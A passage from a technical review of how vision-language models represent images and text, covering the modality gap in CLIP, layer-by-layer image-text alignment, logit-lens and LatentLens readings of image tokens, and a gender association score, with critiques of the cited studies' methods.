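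Real embeddings do poorly on a related test. For each class in standard image collections, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by how close their average embeddings were, once using images and once using text, and measured how much the two rankings disagreed. A score of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means one is the reverse of the other. One CLIP model scored 0.34 on a set of ten classes but about 0.5 on sets of a hundred, which is what two unrelated rankings would give. A SigLIP model scored about 0.5 on every set. Subtracting the means fully aligns the two sets of embeddings in the four-vector example because their internal arrangements match perfectly, which is evidently not the case in CLIP.

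Measures of internal arrangement can also disagree. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairwise similarities in one set of embeddings with those in another, so it depends on the size of the similarities as well as their order. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that stronger models have more similar representations, a trend that was striking with nearest-neighbour overlap but very weak with CKA. In the paper's own experiments, subtracting each model's mean and rescaling consistently raised the measured alignment between models.

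### Why images and text end up apart

*Mind the Gap*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), introduced the term "modality gap". They plotted embeddings from several dual-encoder models with UMAP and found the two types of input in separate regions, whether the model paired text with photographs, videos or medical images. For 5,000 photographs and captions, CLIP's mean image embedding and mean text embedding were 0.82 apart.

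According to Liang and colleagues, image and text embeddings are separated even before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs to a narrow cone of similar directions. In one randomly initialised image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. When the researchers initialised a network 25 times and gave every version the same data, each version produced its own cone. The two encoders of a model like CLIP therefore start with different cones, and this would happen even if both processed images.

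One might expect training to pull the cones together. For a batch of N image vectors xᵢ and matching text vectors yᵢ, CLIP's training reduces

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

along with the same expression with images and text swapped. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss penalises near misses. Only the differences between dot products matter, because adding a constant to all of them cancels out. In the four-vector example, the first entry contributes −9 to every dot product between an image and a word, so it has no effect on the loss.

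Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's trained image and text embeddings towards or away from each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, so closing the gap increased the loss. At higher temperatures, a smaller gap gave a lower loss.

They then trained two models from scratch to compare the effects of initialisation and training. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, which started with almost no gap. So contrastive training can create a gap on its own, although the final gap was considerably larger in the model that started with one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulates an idealised case without the other proposed causes, finds that a gap remains, and suggests "contrastive gap" as a better name.

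Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the separation between image and text embeddings to unequal information. A photograph of a dog also shows the lawn, the weather and the dog's colour, but its caption may be just "a dog". The image encoder processes the photograph without the caption, so it can't select only the details the caption mentions, and this limits how close training can bring matching pairs. After that, training can reduce the loss further by pushing mismatched images and captions apart, which tends to separate all images from all text.

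They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of these attributes the captions mentioned. Fuller captions produced smaller gaps, and when the captions covered every attribute, training closed the gap even if it had been large at the start. In a set of real web images, deleting half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap, as expected. This is good evidence that caption detail affects the gap, since the experiments changed it directly.

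However, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions a gap can persist even when every image has a perfect partner. If the two groups start as tight, distant clusters, early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. All images then share one coordinate along that line and all texts share another, as with the first entry in the four-vector example. From then on, if the matching between the two groups is sufficiently balanced, training leaves those coordinates unchanged. It aligns the pairs in all other directions, and the gap remains at right angles to those directions.

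This seems to conflict with the digit experiment, in which full captions closed a large initial gap. The difference may be because Chowers and colleagues moved the points directly in their simulations, whereas Schrodi and colleagues trained whole encoders, where changing one embedding affects the others. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also lists insufficient training and mismatched pairs among the proposed causes, and criticises most of this work for relying on numerical examples with few data pairs. Most plausibly, initialisation creates a gap, the loss does little to remove it, and sparse captions widen it. How much each contributes in a large commercial dataset is unknown.

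### What happens when researchers close the gap

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) includes a PCA plot of OpenAI's CLIP embeddings for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, that shows a large gap between images and text. The paper also compares separately trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families. Once the means are subtracted, a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) roughly maps one model's image embeddings onto another's, and the same transformation works for text. The absolute position of a cluster is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the angles between images and captions are similar across models.

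Sharma and Saxena provide the closest real counterpart to the four-vector example. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, the gap between the image and text means lay almost entirely along the first principal component, which accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance. Subtracting the full means still left detectably different image and text distributions in 21 of the 23 combinations.

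A smaller gap between image and text embeddings does not necessarily mean a better model. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, if anything. Other differences between the models probably explain this, because models with smaller gaps did better once the researchers controlled for factors such as model size. Xu and Leiva also found that the size of the gap did not necessarily predict how well a model could find the right image for a caption.

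Changing the gap within one model avoids the problem of comparing different models, but the results are just as mixed. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings, accuracy was highest with a larger gap on one set of ten everyday categories and with a smaller gap on satellite images. Most gains were under one percentage point. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also led CLIP to assign fewer face photographs to crime-related or animal labels in all seven racial groups, but widening it too far made the animal labels more common.

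Gupta and colleagues found that closing the gap by shifting the embeddings significantly reduced CLIP's classification accuracy. Chowers and colleagues report no loss of accuracy when they moved one group of embeddings towards the other's mean. Sharma and Saxena suggest that such results disagree because "closing the gap" covers several different operations. They compared four of these operations on the same models. The table gives the average change in classification accuracy (in percentage points), in recall for searches among only images or only captions, and in a ranking score for searches of a mixed collection. Recall and the ranking score run from 0 to 1.

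| Operation | Classification | Ordinary search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each group's mean along the main gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete that direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full group means and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The four-vector example explains the last column. A search that starts from the cat image returns the dog image before the word "cat", because everything in the same group is closer. Sharma and Saxena found ranking scores close to zero in a larger set of mixed searches, where the right answer was always in the other group, until they removed the gap direction.

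In the example, the gap doesn't affect classification because it contributes −9 to the score of both words. In a real model, captions differ slightly in position along the gap direction, so the gap raises the scores of some labels and lowers others. In one test, subtracting the gap changed 27% of CLIP and SigLIP's predictions. Accuracy fell by only 2.06 percentage points, because 7.82% of all images went from right to wrong and 5.76% went from wrong to right.

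Chowers and colleagues make a better case for closing the gap, based on robustness rather than accuracy. Suppose noise moves the word "cat" from (−3, 1, 0) to (−3.2, 1, 0). Its squared distance from the cat image rises from 36 to 38.44, which is more than the 38 between that image and "dog", so a model that compares straight-line distances now picks the wrong word. If the gap is first closed by shifting the words by 6, the same noise leaves "cat" at a squared distance of 0.04 and "dog" at 2, so the model still picks "cat". Chowers and colleagues found that closing the gap in real models made answers more stable when they added noise or rephrased the captions.

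Sharma and Saxena's account covers only dual encoders, and they warn that it does not extend directly to models that generate text. It also explains only part of the difference between images and text. Methods such as sparse autoencoders can be used to study the rest.

### Written words that dominate a picture

Images and text can lack overlap in meaning as well as in embedding space. When a picture contains writing, the image encoder has to process both. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) used such pictures in *Language-Biased Image Classification* to test whether a word must share its meaning with a picture to override it.

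Lemesle and colleagues borrowed their design from psychology. People take longer to name a pictured object when a mismatched word is printed over it, and the delay is greater when the word is related in meaning to the object. The usual explanation is that the word and the picture activate a common set of concepts, so related ones are harder to tell apart. The researchers printed each of 150 words in red across each of 274 pictures, giving 41,100 combinations. Some words were broad, such as "animal", and others specific, such as "dog". CLIP then chose the best label for each picture from either a broad or a specific list.

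CLIP changed its original answer in 92.77% of cases when the printed words and the labels were both broad, and in 73.97% when both were specific. Even when the printed word was not among the possible labels, the answer changed in 41.24% of cases for broad words and 28.29% for specific ones. Some of the new answers were related to the printed word, which suggests that CLIP connected the writing with its meaning and did not just match identical words.

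The task's ambiguity can explain part of this, since "a photo of a dog" might reasonably describe a photo of the word "dog". Lemesle and colleagues tried a label that mentioned the printed word and asked what picture was beneath it. With specific words and labels, the rate of changed answers was much lower but not negligible, at 34.92%.

Lemesle and colleagues found no clear link between whether a printed word changed CLIP's answer and how close the word was in meaning to the original label, as scored by a separate language model. They also compared the image encoder's outputs for every pair among 156 pictures, with and without a printed word. Adding a word made all the outputs more alike, but pictures from the same category still formed groups, and the pattern looked similar whether the word was "animal" or "person". They conclude that the encoder represents a written word separately from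 a picture of the same thing. On this view, the word changes CLIP's answer without any semantic overlap with the picture, though it does overlap with the text encoder's output for the matching label.

The comparison of picture pairs is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. In the example with four vectors, suppose that printing "cat" on a picture adds (0, 2, 0), the same direction that marks a pictured cat. The dog image becomes (3, 2, 1), which the model now labels "cat", and the cat image becomes (3, 3, 0). The difference between the two images is unchanged, and their cosine similarity rises from 0.90 to 0.94. This matches what Lemesle and colleagues saw, even though the word and the picture share their meaning completely in this example. The lack of any effect of relatedness is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that in CLIP a printed word can override a picture whether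 or not the two are close in meaning.

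## Overlap layer by layer inside the language model

CLIP compares an image with text once, after both encoders have finished. In a decoder-based VLM, image tokens and text tokens pass through dozens of layers together, so they could be far apart at one layer and mixed at another. Researchers disagree about where the two become similar. Some evidence points to the first layer, some to a layer about two thirds of the way through, and some to the last few layers.

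The overlap explanation depends on where in the model image and text tokens begin to overlap. Attention transfers information from the image to the text tokens. If this transfer finishes in earlier layers, the overlap can't have affected it.

### What the connector changes

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, tested whether images that are close together in the vision encoder's output stay close after the connector. They measured nearest-neighbour overlap by comparing each image's closest 10, 50 or 100 neighbours before and after the connector. In LLaVA and Idefics2, between 45% and 62% of neighbours stayed the same, depending on the number of neighbours and the image collection, compared with only 8% to 16% in Qwen2.5-VL.

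Despite this loss, Qwen2.5-VL's connector made the vectors more useful in another test. Li and colleagues searched a collection of bird photographs for pictures of the same species, using vectors from before and after the connector. Recall in the top five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. They suspect the results differ because Qwen's developers kept training the vision encoder with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours were only slightly easier to search with (rank correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.28).

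An image's nearest neighbours can change without any information being lost. Suppose image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. If the connector triples the first entry of every vector, B moves to (3, 0) and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. If only the closest neighbour counts, the overlap for A is now 0, but dividing the first entry by three would recover the original vectors.

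To look for actual loss, Li and colleagues trained another network to rebuild each patch's original vector from the connector's output. They report that areas with large reconstruction errors reliably predict where models struggle with questions about an image. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and several of the worst reconstructed patches lay in the area containing the answer. The errors may overstate the loss, since a better network might recover more. Still, no later layer can use a detail that disappears at the connector, and the model may then answer from stored knowledge instead. Some language override could start this way, without text distorting the image tokens.

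### Long vectors turn slowly

Neo and colleagues found that image tokens tend to be much longer than word vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, but an update of a given size turns a longer vector less, so an image token can seem hardly to change even when it receives as large an update as a text token. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to the hidden state. A text token of length 5 turns by 45 degrees, and the cosine similarity between its old and new states is 0.71. An image token of length 100 turns by about 3 degrees, and the similarity is 0.999.

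A hidden state's length has less effect on attention, because many language models rescale each hidden state before computing queries and keys. The raw dot product of two tokens' hidden states is therefore a poor guide to how much one token attends to the other.

### The first layer, the middle or the end

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* argues for early alignment by generating pictures from words. To get a direction for a concept such as "giraffe" at a given layer, the researchers took Gemma 3 4B's hidden state for the word and subtracted the average for 100 baseline words. They also centred image tokens by subtracting the average patch vector of a plain grey picture. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey picture over 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between its patches and the word's direction.

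This kind of optimisation can produce meaningless patterns that suit only one model. To discourage them, the method combines coarse and fine versions of the picture, shifts it at random and adds noise. The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5, what the picture showed. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons in pictures from layer 1. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. GPT-5 failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer.

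The hints make a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% for layers 1 and 5. The result for seasons is also less impressive than it looks, since a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Some pictures contained the concept's name in writing, which matches a word to text rather than to how something looks. The researchers did not count these pictures.

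A simpler test used 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In Gemma's early and late layers, the vector for each fruit's name was closer to photographs of that fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, both words were closer to pictures of random noise than to either fruit. This seems to come partly from averaging the patches, because the words still matched the right fruit when the researchers used only the most similar patch. InternVL 3 8B matched words to fruit correctly at every layer. This is good evidence of early alignment for a few concrete things. The failures aren't evidence against it, because the method may not have found a suitable picture.

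Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, reached a later answer. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small text-only model, and trained nothing except a linear connector between them. Because the language model never changed, they could examine it with existing sparse autoencoders that had learned from text alone. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few reusable directions, called features, and one that learned from text should do badly on vectors unlike text. At each layer, they measured the average error on the N image tokens:

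E = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − SAE(vᵢ)‖²

Here vᵢ is the hidden state of image token i and SAE(vᵢ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Venhoff and colleagues also counted how many features the image tokens activated. They then took each image's three strongest features, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any feature's description matched something in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

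Freezing both networks makes the measurement clean, but it may also delay alignment. A language model that trains on images, as most do, can adapt its early layers to them. The frozen model was also less accurate than LLaVA 1.5 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there (72.6% against 87%). The error also grows with the square of a vector's length. If image token vectors are ten times as long as text token vectors, the same relative error makes E 100 times as large.

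In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) place alignment even later. They mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, and repeated some tests on PaliGemma 2 10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. In their account, early layers process text while image tokens stay almost unchanged, and the model retrieves visual information near the end. *Process-then-Retrieve*, a version of the work listed for ICLR 2026, calls this arrangement a primary contributor to language override.

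Part of their evidence is the cosine similarity between each image token and the same token one layer later. It stayed high until layer 10, then declined gradually to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. This shows that image tokens changed direction more in later layers, but not whether they turned toward text, because the measure doesn't compare them with text. The high similarity in the early layers could also be explained by image tokens starting out as long vectors.

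Shanbhag and colleagues also used activation patching. They copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It averaged 0.20 when they copied image states and 34.23 when they copied text states. The other two models showed the same contrast.

Much of that contrast follows from the design. The text states include the last token, whose final hidden state determines the answer, so overwriting it with a state from layers 2–4 discards nearly all of the model's computation. Old image states may have little effect because image tokens contain much the same information in early and late layers, or because the last three layers don't use them at all. If those layers don't use them, the visual information must have reached the text tokens earlier, which would contradict the claim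 of late retrieval. Copying in image states from a different picture could distinguish the two explanations, because it would change the answer only if the last layers still used the image.

The attention results are also hard to interpret. In PaliGemma-3B, the last token's average attention weight was about 0.005 for each text token and less than 0.001 for each image token in most layers, with a peak of 0.0013 for image tokens at layer 16. But the model has 1,024 image tokens and the prompt is short, so the image could receive more total attention than the text. The peak can't be right as stated, because 1,024 weights averaging 0.0013 add up to 1.33, and a token's attention weights can't add up to more than 1. When Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the 20 heads that attended most to the image, the share of captions that a judge model accepted fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions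 stayed at 68%.

Swapping vectors at the model's input is more informative about overlap. For each of eight caption words, Shanbhag and colleagues found the image token with the highest cosine similarity and replaced it with the word's own vector. Attention to those positions increased in early, middle and late layers, so a word and its nearest image token were not interchangeable. The researchers attribute the increase to words needing more processing than image tokens, which an encoder has already interpreted.

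### How one model could give different answers

The four-vector example shows how two of these measures can place the same alignment at different layers. Suppose the vectors are hidden states at an early layer, with the cat image at (3, 1, 0) and the word "cat" at (−3, 1, 0). A later layer subtracts 6 from the first entry of every image vector, which makes each one equal to its word's vector.

| Measure for the cat image | Early layer | Later layer |
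|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to "cat" | −0.8 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting each group's mean | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error of an autoencoder that learned from the words | 36 | 0 |

An autoencoder trained only on the words "cat" and "dog" would treat −3 as a constant first entry and need just two features, one for each animal. Given the early cat image, it would activate the right feature but return (−3, 1, 0), which is 6 away from the original. Its error would therefore suggest that the image and word align only at the later layer, although subtracting the means shows that they were aligned from the start. The similarity between the cat image's vectors at consecutive layers would be 1 until the shift, where it would drop to −0.8, but this drop wouldn't show that the image had moved towards the word.

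This probably explains some of the disagreement, since *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* centres its vectors and Venhoff and colleagues report the raw error. It can't explain all of it, because the "cat" feature in the example is active at the early layer, while in the real model feature descriptions matched the pictures much better at later layers.

The findings may conflict because image tokens resemble text from a different layer than the one they are in. Shanbhag and colleagues report that under LatentLens, a method that compares image tokens with words in context, image tokens entering the language model look more like text from its later layers than from its early ones. An early-layer autoencoder would miss that resemblance. The dispute may also partly reflect real differences between Gemma 3, a frozen Gemma 2 and PaliGemma.

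### Models that keep images and text apart

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared image and text tokens directly in models with different training histories. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on both images and text from the start and can generate both. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U started from a language model already trained on text. The researchers took 10,000 captioned photographs and calculated the median cosine similarity between image and text tokens at every layer.

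In two sizes of Chameleon, it stayed below 0.10 throughout. LLaVA and Emu3 both began at about 0.2, but by the last layers LLaVA had risen to 0.5 and Emu3 had fallen to 0. Serra and colleagues then grouped the tokens with a clustering method that takes length into account, and scored how close each cluster came to containing only one kind of token. Chameleon and Emu3 scored a perfect 1 at every layer. LLaVA's score fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6, so many of its late clusters were mixed. The other three models that started from a language model behaved like LLaVA.

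Janus and VILA-U can also generate images, so image generation alone does not keep image and text tokens apart. But unlike Chameleon and Emu3, they use image encoders trained with captions. The separation in Chameleon and Emu3 could therefore come from their encoders, from training on both images and text from the start, or from both.

Chameleon and Emu3 can answer questions about pictures even though their image and text tokens barely overlap. Much of the visual information passes through a single token, the marker that closes the image. In Chameleon, this marker received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image between layers 2 and 6. To see what information it carried, Serra and colleagues measured what fraction of its nearest neighbours across 10,000 animal photographs came from pictures of the same animal. The fraction exceeded 0.4. Chameleon's last image token received even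 more attention in later layers, between 66% and 86%, but its fraction was close to zero, so high attention alone evidently doesn't mean that a token carries useful information.

When Serra and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the end marker, captions got worse in both models, more so than when they blocked all the image tokens. In LLaVA, the visual information was spread across many image tokens. Attention can therefore carry visual information between separate regions, as its learned query and key matrices should allow. This weakens the argument that a VLM must bring images and text together to use them.

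### Effects of the connector and the task

Two vision-language models built on the same language model can still represent images differently. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) compared LLaVA-NeXT, which has a small connector, with OmniFusion, which has a more elaborate, transformer-based one. Both were built on Mistral-7B. The study measured anisotropy at each layer, defined as the share of the tokens' variance that lies along its largest principal component. The anisotropy of image tokens rose towards the middle layers and then fell in LLaVA-NeXT, but stayed low in OmniFusion.

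Image tokens in OmniFusion also varied along more dimensions. Mussabayev and Mussabayev estimated the number of dimensions from the ratio of each token's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which tends to be closer to 1 when the data fill more dimensions. Text tokens in both models dropped to about 20 dimensions within the first few layers, although each vector has 4,096 entries.

These measurements come from only 16 examples and cover each kind of token separately, not the distance between the two kinds. They do suggest that the connector affects image tokens deep into the language model, so a layer number from one model may not apply to another with the same backbone.

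They also report that a single matrix can turn the tokens at one layer into those at the next almost perfectly, and they take this as evidence that the layers are nearly linear. For the text tokens, this is less informative than it appears, because there were only 1,563 of them, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can fit that many vectors exactly if they are linearly independent. The result is more informative for the 21,964 image tokens, where an exact fit isn't guaranteed. In LLaVA-NeXT, the fit for image tokens got slightly worse in later layers.

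Overlap can also vary between tasks within a single model. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that presents the same problem as a picture or in text notation. A chess position appears as a board or a string of letters and numbers, and a molecule as a diagram or a one-line chemical formula. The other problems involve sheet music and networks of connected points.

Tang and colleagues averaged all the final-layer hidden states for each input to Qwen2.5-VL and plotted the results with t-SNE. The CIFAR-100 pictures mixed with their category names, but the SEAM pictures and notation formed separate clusters with little overlap. Both the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions showed this pattern.

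The plots don't show how far apart the clusters are, and the two datasets differ in more than difficulty. A CIFAR-100 label is an ordinary word or two, whereas a chess position is a long string of symbols. The average over that string could be far from the average over the image tokens because the string looks like code, even if the model understood the string and the image perfectly. A fairer comparison would use easy and hard questions about the same boards and strings.

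The model's answers are some independent evidence that it handles the two formats differently. The larger Qwen model answered 54.7% of SEAM's text questions and 47.5% of its picture questions correctly, and gave the same answer to both versions 44.7% of the time. Two unrelated solvers with those scores would agree only somewhat less often, about 34% of the time, if they chose at random among the three wrong options when wrong. Tang and colleagues did not test whether answers agreed more often on questions with closer vectors.

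### Which kinds of overlap hold up

In models that add images to an existing language model, image tokens start out in a different region from text tokens by several measures. In LLaVA's early layers, the cosine similarity between the two is low, and clusters contain almost entirely one kind of token. In Gemma 2, an autoencoder trained on text reconstructs early image tokens poorly. Image and text tokens become more alike in later layers by all three measures, but none of these results shows that they align at the same layer in every model.

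The evidence for shared directions at the first layer is narrower. It is strongest for animals and fruit, comes mainly from one model, and depends on subtracting the average image and text vectors. Saini and colleagues explain language override using a text-subspace score, which also concerns shared directions, so image and text tokens could be in separate regions even if the score were high.

If override requires image tokens to lie among text tokens, it should arise mainly in later layers and be less common in models where the two stay apart. Chameleon would be a good test because its image and text tokens remain nearly at right angles. If this explanation is correct, a picture of a wolf howling at the sun should influence Chameleon's answers less than LLaVA's. Serra and colleagues did not test such conflicts. If shared directions are enough, override could begin at the first layer, but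 the same directions also match the word "apple" to an ordinary photograph of an apple without causing an error.

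## Reading image tokens as words

Distances and similarity scores measure how close image tokens are to text in general, but the overlap explanation also implies that they resemble particular words. If a model outputs "cup" for an image of an empty table because its image tokens lie too close to text, the tokens for the bare tabletop should resemble "cup". Several methods, called lenses, list the words a hidden state most resembles.

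### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the calculation that a VLM uses to choose its next word and applies it to any token at any layer, including image tokens, which the model itself never turns into words:

p(word j) = exp(uⱼ · h) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · h)

Here h is the hidden state, uⱼ is the model's learned vector for word j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with vectors (0, 2, 0) for "cat", (0, 0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 0, 0) for "the". An image token with the hidden state (1, 1.5, 0.5) gets logits of 3, 1 and 1. That gives "cat" a probability of 79% and the other two about 11% each, so the lens reads the token as "cat".

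The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for text-only models. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, were among the first to apply it to image tokens, using LLaVA 1.5 and the earlier model InstructBLIP. They measured the share of words in an image's captions that the lens recovered, which rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell. Neo and colleagues also found that LLaVA's image tokens became easier to read as words in later layers, although its training doesn't directly reward image tokens for resembling words.

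These results suggest that the language model gradually translates the picture into words, although the lens also works better in later layers, because the vocabulary vectors are meant for hidden states that have passed through the whole model. Suppose the image token above started out as (6, 1.5, 0.5). Its logits would be 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 6 for "the", so the lens would return "the" with a probability of 95%. The token still favours "cat" over "dog" by as much as before, but a large component unrelated to the animal hides this. An unreadable token in an early layer may therefore contain the same information as a readable one in a later layer.

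The lens also favours words that are likely to come next, because the model uses the vocabulary vectors to predict the next word. In one picture, it decoded the image token for the printed word "couch" as "potato". This is a particular problem for studies of language override, because an override would also produce a word that often comes next in text but isn't in the picture, whereas here the word came from the lens.

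In newer models the readings can be poor even at the end. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, used the lens to map where in an image a model finds a given word, and report that these maps often fail on models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They suspect this happens because information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens. They fine-tuned two models with an extra objective. For an image of a cat, it raises the probability of "cat" for patches inside a box around the cat and lowers it everywhere else. They report sharper maps and better results on hallucination tests, with no loss in general question answering.

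This fits poorly with the simplest form of the overlap explanation, because the training pushed image tokens towards word vectors, yet the models became more faithful to the picture. But the boxes also taught the models where objects are, which may account for the improvement. Moving a cat patch towards "cat" is also different from moving every patch towards the most common directions in text, which Saini and colleagues blame for language override.

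### Image tokens that decode to an empty word

Some image tokens decode to the same meaningless text at layer after layer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, noticed them while LLaVA 1.5 was describing a photograph of a phone. Tokens on the phone decoded to nonsense at first and to words such as "phone" after layer 20. Several background tokens, which received a lot of attention, decoded to the word fragment "kwiet" at almost every layer.

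Chen and colleagues call these inert tokens and looked for them in 500 photographs. For each image token, they took the word that the lens returned at the most layers and scored it by multiplying three quantities: the share of layers with that word, a measure of how often the same word dominated other tokens, and a measure of how much attention the token received. They then listed the words with unusually high average scores. An image token counts as inert if listed words make up a large enough share of its readings.

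When a model named an object that wasn't in the picture, the heads that attended most to the image gave a larger share of that attention to inert tokens. Chen and colleagues take this as a cause of hallucination. They reduced hallucination by strengthening attention to the image in up to 450 heads, chosen because they attended strongly to image tokens that weren't inert. The share of LLaVA 1.5's captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, but accuracy on POPE rose only from 84.8% to 86.2%.

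Another of their experiments weakens the causal claim. If inert tokens caused the errors, reducing attention to them should have helped further. Chen and colleagues tried four strengths of a penalty on this attention, and the share of captions with a nonexistent object rose slightly at every strength, to between 19.0% and 20.2%. Attention to inert tokens may simply be higher when the model has found nothing relevant in the image.

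A reading of "kwiet" also doesn't prove that a token is empty. The image token (6, 1.5, 0.5) decoded to "the" but still distinguished a cat from a dog. Replacing tokens gives better evidence. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens for an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 per image, with an average token, and LLaVA 1.5 then failed on 87% of the questions about the object that it had answered correctly before. When they replaced the few tokens with unusually long vectors, which earlier work had found mostly in the background, it failed on only 3%. If inert tokens are of this type, they contribute little information about individual objects.

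Chen and colleagues found that the problem was much worse in a version of LLaVA 1.5 that had not yet learned to follow instructions, where inert tokens received almost all the attention. They suggest that early training teaches the model to put redundant visual information in these tokens, but they have not established how this happens.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens compares every layer with the same fixed list of vocabulary vectors. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, instead compare image tokens with hidden states that the language model produces when it reads ordinary sentences. Their method has three steps:

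1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and store the hidden states of their words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between an image token and every stored hidden state, from all eight layers.
3. Return the words with the highest similarity, along with the captions they came from.

For a patch of a church tower, LatentLens returned "clocks" from a caption about a large tower with clocks. Because it matches the image token with a word's own hidden state, it is less likely to return the next word. In the picture where the logit lens gave "potato", LatentLens gave "couch".

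To compare the lenses, Krojer and colleagues showed GPT-5 an image with a box around one patch and its eight neighbours, together with the five closest words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed reasonably well with human judgments on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

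Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% by comparison with the model's input word embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The difference was largest in early layers. In nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in those layers, while LatentLens made 60% to 85% interpretable at almost every layer. Tuned Lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the logit lens, did no better than the logit lens alone.

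The gradual translation that Wei and colleagues and Neo and colleagues saw was therefore partly an effect of the lens. Image tokens resemble words as soon as they enter the language model, which supports the early alignment found in Gemma, but in most cases they resemble words as represented at a middle layer. With the SigLIP encoder and the OLMo language model, image tokens at the input mostly matched text from layer 8. With SigLIP and Qwen2, image tokens at every layer most closely matched text from layer 16.

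The nine models also show that this resemblance requires little training. Krojer and colleagues froze both the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. Image tokens were just as interpretable with a linear connector, and they were still interpretable when the encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. So an encoder's output can end up close to words even if the encoder never learned from language.

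Two features of the test favour LatentLens. Its stored words all come from descriptions of photographs, so even a poor match is likely to name something that could appear in a photograph, whereas the logit lens can return punctuation or half a word. The standard is also lenient, because only one word in five has to fit, and that word can refer to another part of the picture. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may influence the results.

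LatentLens also performed unevenly on six existing models. It made 86% of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and between 55% and 62% in LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words that LatentLens returns affect the model's answers.

### A score for gender associations

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, report that when a picture shows someone whose gender isn't visible, image tokens often lie closer to female words while the model answers "male". This is visual bias in the social sense, but it also tests whether closeness to particular words predicts the model's answer, a question that matters most when the two disagree.

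Their measure is the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). It starts with two lists of equal size, one of male words such as "man", "father" and "husband", the other of their female counterparts. Each male word has the label −1 and each female word +1. At a chosen layer, Marin-Llobet and colleagues use the LatentLens procedure to place each image token in the same space as the words, then find its k nearest words by cosine similarity and average their labels:

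LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

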